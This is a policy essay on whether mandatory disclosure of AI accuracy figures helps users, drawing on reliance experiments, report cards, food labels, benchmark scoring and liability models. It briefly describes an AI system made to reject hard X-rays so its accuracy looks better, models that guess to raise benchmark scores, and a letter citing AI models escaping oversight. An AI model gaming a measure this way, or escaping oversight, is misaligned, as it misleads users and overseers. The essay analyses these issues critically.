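As with loan costs and fuel economy, the effect of an accuracy figure probably depends on what people already believe. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants read five transcripts of a 1950s American television game show. In each, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts. Only some participants learned its score before deciding whether to switch.

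| Accuracy of the AI | Transcripts on which people switched to the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Accuracy disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

Participants who did not know the score expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. The two weaker versions were less accurate than that, so people relied on them less when the score was disclosed. The best version was about as accurate as participants expected, and disclosure did not significantly change how much they relied on it. When the score was hidden, using the worst version made participants less accurate than they had been on their own, and disclosure prevented this.

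Disclosure should also have made people rely much more on the best version. On those transcripts, participants working alone were right only about 37% of the time, barely better than guessing among three contestants. But their average confidence in their own guesses was about 60%, and the AI's accuracy figure could not correct that overconfidence, so an AI with 60% accuracy looked no better to them than their own judgment.

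Real disclosures would probably be less useful than the one in this study, which gave the AI's score on the same five transcripts the participant was judging. A published benchmark score is based on other people's questions. Even with the more relevant figure, participants switched to the worst AI version's guess on 14% of transcripts, although a random guess was more likely to be right.

#### Published figures and personal experience

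Users also judge a system by what they see it do. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large experiments that varied both the accuracy participants were told a model had and the accuracy they then observed. Both affected how often people changed their predictions to match the model's, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the observed accuracy. A good published score may therefore lose its influence once users notice mistakes.

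Later work added a confidence score for each prediction. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, told participants that a model was 60% or 90% accurate and then let them watch it get 55% or 95% of cases right. Stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow the model more than the confidence scores did. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a related study by Yu and colleagues, in which people's trust in a system grew with experience if it was at least 70% accurate and fell if it was less accurate.

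Experience might protect people from false figures. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) reports an experiment in which the researchers sometimes lied to people about an AI's accuracy. People agreed more with an AI that was 90% accurate than with one that was 60% accurate, even when the researchers said the better one was only 60% accurate. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because anyone who is right more than half the time will agree more with a more accurate AI, even without looking at its answers. When people knew the truth about the 90% accurate AI, they still got only 65% of cases right, so they must often have overruled it when it was correct.

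Making an accuracy figure easier to understand may not help people use the system better. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's stated accuracy, but that this understanding did not necessarily lead them to rely on the system more appropriately or make better decisions with it.

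### Deciding which answers to follow

A person can follow an AI system as often as she should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss due to following AI too often or too rarely from the loss due to failing to tell its good advice from its bad. It measures reliance only in cases where the person and the AI disagree, because when they agree the decision is the same either way.

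Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about 100 patients. The AI is right in 60 cases and the doctor in the other 40. If she can't tell which cases are which, she should always follow the AI, and will be right 60 times. If she follows it for half of the patients, chosen at random, she will be right only 50 times on average. An accuracy figure that showed how much better the AI was in such cases could prevent these extra errors.

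Now suppose that the AI also reports its confidence, which is high for 50 patients and low for the other 50. It is right about 45 of the first group and 15 of the second. The doctor should follow it only when its confidence is high. She will then be right 45 times by following it and 35 times by overruling it, or 80 times in all. She cannot work out which 50 patients to follow it for from its overall accuracy alone. If she follows it for 50 patients chosen at random, she relies on it exactly as often as she should but is right only 50 times in all.

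#### General warnings

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. This notice is less informative than an accuracy figure because it is equally true of good and bad systems. It is also the same for every answer, so it can't help users tell which answers are wrong.

A general warning may still persuade users to rely less on AI, but that is not always an improvement. In the example without confidence scores, if a warning led the doctor to overrule the AI for ten patients at random, she would make two fewer correct diagnoses on average. The warning would help if she ordered another test instead. Warnings are therefore most useful when people can easily check an answer, such as by opening the source that a chatbot cites.

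#### Confidence scores

A confidence score can show users which answers to check. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants working alone were right 65% of the time. Some participants also saw how often the AI was right about similar people, such as eight times out of ten.

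Participants who saw these scores were much more willing to follow the AI when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see them followed it about equally at every level of confidence. But the scores did not make participants' final predictions more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who on average did worse than the AI at every level of confidence, so they had no better answer to use when the AI was unsure. The result may not hold for users who have knowledge the AI lacks, such as a doctor who can examine the patient.

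Nine people also saw which facts about a person had contributed to the AI's prediction. These explanations did not help them judge when to follow the prediction, but the group was too small for this result to be conclusive.

Chatbots usually answer in prose without an accuracy score, and the prose can mislead people about how reliable the answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A published hallucination rate is unlikely to help people do this, since it is the same for every answer.

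#### When a good confidence score is not enough

Recent experience can sway people even when they see an accurate confidence score. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made 30 diagnoses with a simulated AI that always showed a well-calibrated confidence score. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI.

When doctors at first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust in it was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These differences don't prove that trust caused the mistakes, because doctors who trust AI may differ from those who don't, but they are consistent with people reacting too strongly to recent successes and failures.

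The researchers then had the AI present arguments against its own answer when a user's trust was high and for it when trust was low. In experiments with doctors and laypeople, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. But the method required users to report their trust after every case. The researchers could not accurately infer trust from behaviour alone, so a developer would find the method hard to build into an ordinary product.

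### Overconfidence in one's own judgement

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates until they were well calibrated.

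In the main comparison, about 2,000 people each judged statements under five arrangements. The accuracy figures include the statements that the AI decided on its own:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People decide without the AI's probability for each statement | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three probabilities: low, middling or high | 72.5% |
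| The AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |
| The AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest without its probability for each | 74.7% |

Showing people the AI's probability for each answer raised their accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. A three-level version worked as well as the exact probability, so a simple display like a traffic light might be enough for this kind of task.

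But people who saw the AI's probability still did slightly worse than the AI would have done alone, at about 73.3%. They improved on the AI's judgment when it was unsure. In an earlier stage of the study, participants were right 62% of the time when the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to agree with it. Letting the AI decide those cases raised accuracy by a further 2.6 points, a gain that better disclosure had not achieved.

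Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI about the right weight but gave their own information too much. In the earlier stage, 16% of the statements that participants called definitely true were false, and 29% of those they called definitely false were true. This explanation may not apply everywhere, since earlier research found that people followed AI too little because they had too little confidence in it. People also put in about 10% less effort when they saw the AI's probability, but this seems to have affected the quality of their own information only slightly.

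GPT-4o is now an old model. People may be less able to improve on the answers of a newer model that can search the web, and their reluctance to follow it would then hurt their accuracy more.

### Which mistakes a figure can correct

Disclosure is best at correcting over-reliance on systems that are worse than people think. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy labels helped participants avoid low-quality systems, and Bhattacharya and colleagues found that a poor score made people follow weak advice less often. A disclosure rule is therefore likely to help most in markets where users expect too much and the figures are reliable enough to separate bad products from good ones.

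Under-reliance is harder to correct with an accuracy figure, because the user has to compare the AI with herself and may overrate her own judgement. A regulator could require developers to publish people's scores on the same test alongside the AI's. Someone who learns that people like her get 37% of cases right may be more willing to follow an AI that gets 60%. None of these experiments tested this comparison, which could mislead a specialist who is better than the average person. A hospital could give its doctors a more relevant figure by recording how often each doctor was right when disagreeing with the AI.

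An overall accuracy figure does little for users who have already chosen the right system and rely on it about as often as they should, because their remaining mistakes come from following it when it is wrong. To reduce those mistakes, a rule would have to cover what the product displays as well as its documentation. For example, it could require developers who can produce well-calibrated confidence scores to show them beside the answers. This would most help users who can check an uncertain answer or who have information the AI lacks.

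## How developers change their products once figures are public

Publishing an AI system's error rate can lead its developer to improve the system even if most users never read the figure, because reviewers, rivals and large customers can see it. Craswell calls this a dynamic effect. But developers may also neglect whatever the figure doesn't measure. Disclosure has had both effects in other markets, sometimes in the same one.

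### Why sellers respond to figures that few customers read

A company that buys software for 50 hospitals has good reason to study error rates that no single doctor would look up. A developer that fears losing this customer may improve its product, and the improvement will also reach small clinics that never compared figures.

Sellers also read the figures published about them. The US government has published quality measures for nursing homes on a website, Nursing Home Compare, since 2002. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* describes a 2004 survey of administrators, about half of whom replied. Of those who replied, 80% had looked at their home's first report card, but their response to it depended on whether they thought the scores were valid. Several measures, including pain and the use of physical restraints, improved after the website opened, largely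 because of steps the homes took.

Fear of losing customers may not be the only reason managers respond to public ratings. The US Department of Veterans Affairs began publishing ratings for its own 134 nursing homes in 2018. These homes face different financial and market incentives from private ones, yet Davila, Mills and colleagues (2021) report in *Quality Improvement Efforts in VA Community Living Centers Increased Following Public Reporting* that the homes' efforts to improve quality increased after the ratings came out, though greater effort doesn't guarantee better care.

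### Effort moves to what the figure measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained that if an employer pays only for results it can measure, workers will spend less time on everything else. Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested this with 126 workers in Chinese factories in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*. A bonus for producing more led the workers to sacrifice quality, which it did not reward.

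Suppose an AI developer faces a similar choice, with 10 units of effort to divide between accuracy, which the law requires it to publish, and clear explanations, which nobody measures. The value to users is the square root of the effort on accuracy plus the square root of the effort on explanations, so each extra unit spent on either one adds less value than the unit before.

| | Effort on accuracy | Effort on explanations | Value to users |
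| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the figure is public | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Effort shifts to accuracy | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Effort shifts and also grows to 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 4.65 |

Users lose if a developer only shifts effort from explanations to accuracy, but they gain if it also increases its total effort enough. If four fifths of the effort goes to accuracy, the total has to grow by about 11% to make up for the imbalance. If nine tenths goes to accuracy, it has to grow by 25%, and if the developer gives up on explanations entirely, it has to double.

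However, the developer may not have started from an even split. If users could not judge accuracy, the developer might have put 2 units into accuracy and 8 into explanations, which users can see. The value would then have been 4.24. If a published figure led the developer to split its effort evenly, the value would rise to 4.47 with the same total effort. Disclosure is therefore most useful for qualities that developers neglect because users can't see them.

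### Food labels in Chile

In June 2016, Chile began requiring warning labels on packaged foods that contained too much sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. The first limits for solid foods included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied the effect on breakfast cereals, using nutritional data on 94 products and the purchases of 524,000 Walmart customers.

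Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones. The drop was about 40% for cereals that people had believed to be low in calories, but small and temporary for cereals they already knew were not low in calories. Manufacturers changed their recipes, which reduced average sugar content by 11.5% and calorie content by 2.8%.

Recipe changes made the labels much more beneficial to consumers. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimate that if manufacturers had changed nothing, consumers would have gained the equivalent of 1.1% of their spending on cereal. Price changes alone would have reduced this gain by 7%, because unlabelled cereals became more expensive. When manufacturers could also change their recipes, the gain was 1.8% of spending, about 70% larger than if they had changed nothing.

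Many manufacturers did only enough to avoid a label. Of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit in 2016, nine were below it by 2018, and six of those had between 20 and 22.5 grams. According to the model, the limit that best informs shoppers is too lenient, because a lower one would give manufacturers more reason to cut sugar. Setting the limit to account for manufacturers' response would reduce sugar intake by a further 38% and increase consumers' gain by 20%.

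How much sellers change their products also depends on the cost. In *Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025) found that manufacturers reformulated nearly all the yogurts that exceeded the limits but only 5% of the cookies. A cheap sweetener can replace the sugar in yogurt, but cookies need sugar for bulk and may crumble without it. Where manufacturers changed their recipes, even shoppers who ignored the labels ate less sugar.

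#### What replaced the sugar

The four warnings did not cover non-sugar sweeteners. *Changes in the Use of Non-nutritive Sweeteners* (Zancheta Ricardo, Corvalán and colleagues, 2021) examined 999 products, mostly sweet foods and drinks, before and after the law. Among products that dropped below the sugar limit, 34.4% began to contain a non-sugar sweetener, compared with 2.8% of products whose sugar status did not change.

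This may or may not have harmed anyone, because the researchers say nobody has established whether eating these sweeteners for many years is safe, especially for children. The finding does little to undermine the estimates for cereals, since the share of cereals with sweeteners stayed at 24%. But a regulator that tracked only sugar would have missed the change. Mexico's later warning labels include a note about sweeteners.

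### Report cards for heart surgeons

A surgeon can lower her patients' death rate by turning away the sickest ones. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, and it added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that the adjustment misses.

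*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients hospitalized with a heart attack in these two states with those in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994. It included patients whether or not they later had surgery, because surgeons can choose whom they operate on but not who has a heart attack.

After the report cards came out, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital costs in the year before treatment, which the researchers used to measure illness, fell by about 4% to 5%. Heart attack patients as a whole were no healthier than before. Their chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, but the increase was only among the healthier patients.

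Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, and more had another heart attack. Hospital spending increased for both sicker and healthier patients, but the healthier ones gained little. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

The death rate of surgery patients within a year of surgery fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to the healthier mix of patients. Anyone who looked only at these patients would have concluded that care had improved, which is how earlier researchers had interpreted such falls.

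The report cards also had one apparent benefit. Teaching hospitals began to treat a larger share of the sickest patients, which suggests that patients were better matched to hospitals. The data cover at most the first four years of the report cards, too short a time for many poor surgeons to leave the field or for others to improve much.

#### An AI system that turns away hard cases

Developers can also improve the figures for X-ray software by making it reject difficult images. Suppose a program reads 100 easy images and gets 95 right, then reads 100 hard ones and gets 60 right. Its accuracy is 77.5%. An update then makes it reject half of the hard images at random. It now gets 125 of 150 images right, or 83%, although it is no better at reading either kind.

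Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness instead of only those who have a particular operation. A hospital could then no longer improve its figures by refusing to operate on a sick patient, because that patient's outcome would still count. For the X-ray software, a rule could require the developer to report the share of all submitted images that the program reads correctly, which falls from 77.5% to 62.5% after the update. The developer should also report how many images the program rejected, since a rejection is much less dangerous than a wrong reading if a veterinarian then looks at the image.

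### Report cards and stars for nursing homes

American nursing homes provide more direct evidence that organizations shift effort to what is measured. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that after the government introduced report cards, homes improved on the published measures and got worse on others. She found no evidence that they spent less on quality overall, so they seem to have shifted effort between parts of care. Whether residents gained depends on how much each part mattered to them, which the scores don't measure.

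The government later added ratings of one to five stars. Brookings' *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (2016) reports that the share of homes with four or five stars overall rose from 35% to 55% between 2009 and 2013. Homes had a strong reason to seek more stars, because after the ratings came out, the market share of one-star homes fell by 8% and that of five-star homes rose by more than 6%. But some of the improvement may not be real. Brookings notes that the ratings relied heavily on homes' own reports, which no system existed to audit.

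Inspections have a different weakness. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that nursing homes respond strongly to an inspection in several core areas of care, but nearly all these changes disappear as soon as it ends. The ratings still predict which homes are better. A figure can therefore exaggerate the quality of every product in a market and still help people choose between them, though it would be less useful for deciding how far to rely on the one they chose.

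### AI tests that reward guessing

Most AI benchmarks count only right answers, which gives developers a reason to make their models guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare such models to students in an exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can only raise the score. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

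Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model that declines | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |
| Model that guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% | 28 |

A developer that wants to lead an accuracy ranking will release the model that guesses. A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this incentive. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a one-point penalty, as in the net score of the AA-Omniscience benchmark, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a three-point penalty, the threshold rises to 75%. Whoever sets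 the penalty for a compulsory test therefore influences how cautious AI systems become.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (programming), that give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few extra tests for hallucination cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing, and that the designers of the main benchmarks should change their scoring. A law requiring developers to publish only their systems' accuracy would make the problem worse.

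However, better scoring would not stop all hallucination. Kalai and colleagues show that some errors arise when a model first learns from text. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Developers also train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

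#### Whether developers have responded

Models can learn to guess less. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for either answering correctly or admitting uncertainty. Before this training, the model rarely declined a question. Afterwards it declined 55% of the questions on a general-knowledge test, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22% to 40%. Out of every 100 questions, the trained model answered about 18 correctly and 27 wrongly. It gave slightly fewer right answers than before but far fewer wrong ones, so it had learned to decline mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

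*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for several models. Moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

Neither experiment tests whether public scores make companies train their models this way, and recent results don't settle the question. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed much less often than the model before it. OpenAI may have been responding to public scores, but it also had its own test and customers who disliked false answers. Claude Fable 5.1 still guessed far more often than Gemini 4 Argon on AA-Omniscience, so public scoring has not made all developers equally cautious.

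A researcher could look for clearer evidence that developers respond to public tests by comparing subjects covered by such a test with subjects that aren't. If new models guessed less only on the covered subjects, developers would probably be responding to the test. If they guessed less on both, the cause could be the test or something else.

### Publishing test questions or keeping them secret

A regulator can make it harder to train for a test by keeping the questions secret, but this may have side effects. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored these effects by simulating an AI market with six developers, 51 groups of consumers and 13 benchmarks. Language models made decisions for the developers, the investors and a regulator over 40 simulated months, while consumers followed fixed rules. In another version, everyone followed fixed rules.

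Developers in the simulation cannot see exactly how a benchmark weights different skills, but they learn which investments raise their scores. The benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do, so developers tend to overinvest in those skills. The researchers measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs that benchmark matched best.

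When all the benchmarks became secret, this gap shrank on ten of the 13. It grew on the other three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and the ability to follow instructions, because the researchers assumed secret questions would test a slightly different mix of skills from public ones.

For example, suppose a model scores 50% on medical knowledge and 80% on general reasoning. It scores 60.5% on a test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. If the secret version weights the two equally, the model scores 65%, although it is no more useful to a doctor. This is roughly what happened with the clinical benchmark, which came to put more weight on reasoning, an area where developers had already invested heavily.

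The simulation is better evidence about scoring than about how developers behave. In the version with fixed rules, at least 93% of the change in the gap came from weighting the same abilities differently, and very little came from developers changing their models. The result also depends on which benchmarks the market starts with. When the researchers included a test of specialist knowledge from the beginning, the gap on the clinical and legal benchmarks never grew in the fixed-rules version.

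Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test, not predictions, and they did not check whether making a real benchmark's questions secret changes the mix of skills it tests. Secret questions are still a sensible protection against memorised answers, but before using them, a regulator could test several models on both the public and secret versions, choosing models that have seen neither, and check that the two versions rank the models similarly on each skill.

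### Reducing the harm and noticing it

When developers could improve one measure by worsening another, the simplest safeguard is to publish figures for both, such as the rates of wrong answers and declined questions. But some things are too expensive to measure every time, and a long list of figures would overwhelm users.

A regulator could therefore keep a few figures fixed and choose others at random each year. In the example with accuracy and explanations, suppose the developer must divide its effort before it learns which figure the regulator will publish. If both are equally likely and the developer wants the best average result, it will split its effort evenly, which is also best for users. However, buyers can't follow a randomly chosen figure from year to year.

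Exact figures also give developers more reason to keep improving than a pass or fail result. Under Chile's first limits, a cereal with 22 grams of sugar per 100 grams and one with 2 grams both avoided a sugar warning, whereas a published figure would have rewarded every reduction. If a regulator uses a cut-off, it should announce stricter levels in advance, as Chile did for 2018 and 2019.

To detect harm, the regulator needs data on unpublished qualities from before the rule begins. Lu needed measures of care that were not on the report cards to show that some parts of nursing care got worse, and Dranove and colleagues needed records of heart attack patients who never had surgery. For AI, the equivalent might be a yearly test of qualities that no developer has to publish, along with records of which requests systems decline and in which languages. Comparing these data with the same data for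 similar products that the rule doesn't cover would help separate the rule's effects from general progress in AI.

Complaints and accidents can provide another check on published figures. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* describes studies that compared nursing homes' own figures with consumer complaints, inspection violations and hospital readmissions. If AI developers' published error rates halve but complaints about wrong answers per million uses stay the same, the regulator should find out why. The test may no longer resemble real use, or people may have started giving the systems harder tasks.

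A decline in an unmeasured quality doesn't prove the rule has failed. In the example where total effort grows to 12, the developer cuts its effort on explanations by more than half, yet users are better off. The regulator should therefore also measure the result users care about, such as how many sick animals get the right diagnosis in clinics that use the software, including animals whose X-rays the software rejected.

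## Choosing between disclosure and other tools

Suppose a disclosure rule covers AI products with 10 million users. Each year 5% of the users see the published figures, half of those understand them, and half of those choose or use a product differently as a result. If each of these 125,000 people gains $20, the figures are worth $2.5 million a year to them. Suppose developers also improve their products because the figures are public, and the improvement is worth 50 cents a year to every user. That adds $5 million, so the rule is worth having if it costs less than $7.5 million a year. If the government spends $1.5 million a year on checks and the rule covers 20 developers, the rule breaks even when they spend an average of $300,000 each a year on compliance.

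| Change to one assumption | Yearly benefit |
| --- | --- |
| None | $7.5 million |
| Half as many users see the figures | $6.25 million |
| The improvement is worth 25 cents per user | $5 million |
| Developers improve nothing | $2.5 million |
| Developers neglect what the figures leave out, and every user loses 25 cents | $0 |

The assumption about developers matters most, because it applies to all 10 million users. It is also the hardest to check, since nobody would notice an improvement worth 50 cents a year. A regulator can instead calculate how large the improvement would have to be to justify the rule. If the rule costs $4 million a year, the improvement must be worth at least 15 cents per user.

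The benefits of a disclosure rule include only gains that would not have happened without it, so a mandate may add little for famous chatbots, which outsiders already test. A specialised product has fewer users, but each may gain more from disclosure. If 5,000 veterinary clinics each gained $400 a year from better performance figures for X-ray software, a rule for that market could cost up to $2 million a year before its costs exceeded its benefits.

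### Telling professionals instead of the public

A regulator may get more benefit from the same figures by sending them to people who are paid to read them. Suppose 2 million of the 10 million users get their AI system through an employer, and the figures lead employers to choose a better system for one in ten of these people. At $20 each, the gain is $4 million, more than all the individual readers gain in the first example. Professional buyers can also use documents that are too long for most consumers. But they help only the people they buy for, and an employer may care more about the price of its screening software than about the applicants the software wrongly rejects.

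Developers can show a regulator things they would not publish, such as secret test questions or details of a model's design. This helps users only if the regulator acts on them, for example by warning the public or ordering a developer to fix a fault. A regulator can also collect information that no test before release would produce. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harm that AI causes in use, because even well-designed safety policies cannot prevent all of it. A rule could give the public a few figures, buyers the full results and the regulator the secret test questions.

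### Certification and minimum standards

A certifier tests a product and awards a seal or grade. This suits buyers who would not understand a hallucination rate, because they only need to look for the seal. But if the pass mark is 80, buyers cannot tell a product that scored 81 from one that scored 99. Publishing the score along with the seal solves this for buyers who want more detail.

A minimum quality standard goes further and forbids the sale of products below a set level. In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland built on Akerlof's model of the used-car market to work out when such a standard helps. In Akerlof's example, where quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, no cars sell at any price. If the law bans the worst third of the cars, those with a quality below ⅔, the rest have an average quality of 4/3. Buyers will pay one and a half times that, which is 2, and at that price every remaining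 owner is willing to sell. The ban secures eight ninths of the gains from trade that perfect disclosure would, and buyers don't have to read any disclosures. The other ninth is lost because some people would have knowingly bought the banned cars at low prices.

Leland found that a standard is more likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, better quality costs little to provide, and hardly anyone values the low-quality version. Software that warns hospitals of sepsis fits this description fairly well, but general chatbots don't, because a cheap model that is often wrong may still be good enough for someone trying to remember the name of a film. Leland also warned that an industry that sets its own standard may set it too high, since keeping out cheap competitors raises prices.

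Standards work better than disclosure when the person who suffers from a bad product did not choose it. A rejected job applicant gains nothing from reading the error rate of an employer's software. But to set a standard, a regulator needs a reliable test and a defensible cut-off, and a mistake in either could remove a useful product from the market. Disclosure can therefore come first, so that the regulator learns what existing products achieve. Once a standard is in force, disclosed figures still help buyers choose among products that meet it.

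### Warranties

A warranty can show users how good a system is even if the developer publishes no accuracy figures. Suppose one X-ray program misreads 20 images in every 1,000 and another misreads 100. Either developer could offer a warranty that pays clinics $50 for each misreading a specialist confirms. If every mistake comes to light, the warranty costs the better developer $1,000 per 1,000 images and the worse one $5,000. If clinics will pay $3 more per image for a program with a warranty, it brings in $3,000 per 1,000 images. Only the better developer profits from offering it, so clinics can tell which program is better.

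If users discover only a fifth of the mistakes, the worse developer pays out just $1,000. It can then profitably offer the same warranty, so users can no longer tell the two developers apart by their warranties. Warranties therefore work best for mistakes that users discover themselves, such as code that does not run, while published test results are more useful for mistakes that users rarely find.

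Some AI companies already offer limited protection of this kind. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, cite Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over material its AI generated. They suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit Microsoft to working harder to avoid infringement.

### Who should pay for a hallucination

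Liability requires someone to compensate people harmed by a bad answer. De Chiara and colleagues ask whether the developer or the professional who used the system should have to do so. In their model, a professional, such as an engineer, must choose between a safe course and a risky one that might injure other people. She can ask an AI system for advice, but when it hallucinates, its advice is no better than a coin toss. She can pay to double-check the advice, which reveals some but not all hallucinations.

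If the engineer is liable, she takes the right amount of care with the system she has. But she cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so the developer cannot charge more for a better system and has no reason to improve it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy to avoid paying damages, but the engineer may follow advice she should have checked. She may also avoid a useful system if she fears for her reputation and knows she won't check the advice.

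Publishing accuracy removes this dilemma in the model. The engineer will pay more for a system that she can see is better, so the developer has reason to invest even though she bears the liability. The researchers illustrate their model with a case in which the risky course would cause harm 30% of the time and a check catches 80% of hallucinations. Putting their numbers into their formulas gives the following results, where "sound advice" means advice that is not a hallucination and the benefit is in the model's own units:

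| Who is liable | Accuracy public? | Sound advice, starting from 50% | Total benefit | Sound advice, starting from 80% | Total benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | No | 50% | 1.12 | 80% | 2.04 |
| Developer | No | 63% | 0.99 | 89% | 2.19 |
| User | Yes | 64% | 1.33 | 94% | 2.22 |

When accuracy is hidden and the technology is poor, making the user liable is better because her checks prevent a lot of harm. Once starting accuracy passes about 65%, making the developer liable is better because further improvement is worth more than checking. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best liability rule may change as AI improves. Disclosure raises the total benefit in both cases, but by much less when the system is already good.

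The model assumes that users understand the published accuracy perfectly and respond to it rationally, which the experiments on AI labels give good reason to doubt. It also assumes that there is only one developer and that victims receive full compensation. In practice, a victim may never learn that an AI system made the mistake, or the user may be unable to pay. De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the user double-checked the advice. This rule leads to more checking than is worthwhile, and courts would need proof that the user checked.

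Disclosure and liability can also undermine each other. A company that published its AI system's error rate might argue that users knew the risk, so the developer owes them nothing. One essay in The Regulatory Review objects that companies already use warnings this way to escape responsibility for defective products. A disclosure law should therefore state that publishing a figure does not reduce a developer's liability. Published test results could then help victims by showing what the developer knew.

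### Positions in the AI debate

Bommasani and colleagues see transparency as a sound early step for California, partly because policymakers still lack the evidence to design more detailed rules. They want developers to publish more about topics like testing before release, and independent evaluators to verify what developers say. They also recommend legal protection for these evaluators and for whistleblowers. They take no position on any particular bill.

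Other groups consider transparency insufficient without binding standards. On September 16, 2026, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They asked Congress to let the government set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI and to require independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories argue that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose, and they point to incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight. They also want states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

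The letter is about catastrophic risk, so its argument applies only partly to ordinary accuracy. Someone who picks a poor chatbot can read the disclosed figures and switch, but people harmed by an escaped AI agent never chose to use it. The argument for binding standards is therefore strongest when a system harms people other than its customers, as hiring software and medical tools can also do.

The third position is that government rules burden innovation and speech. Inserra and colleagues argue that developers express themselves when they decide what to train a model on, which sources it uses and what tone it takes. They fear that the FTC's proposed statement on accuracy would make companies slower to update their systems, since any change might disappoint some users' expectations. They object to the government judging AI answers. A duty to publish test scores would interfere much less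 with what a model can say, but it could still delay updates if developers had to finish every test before release. Allowing a few days after release for automated tests could reduce this delay.

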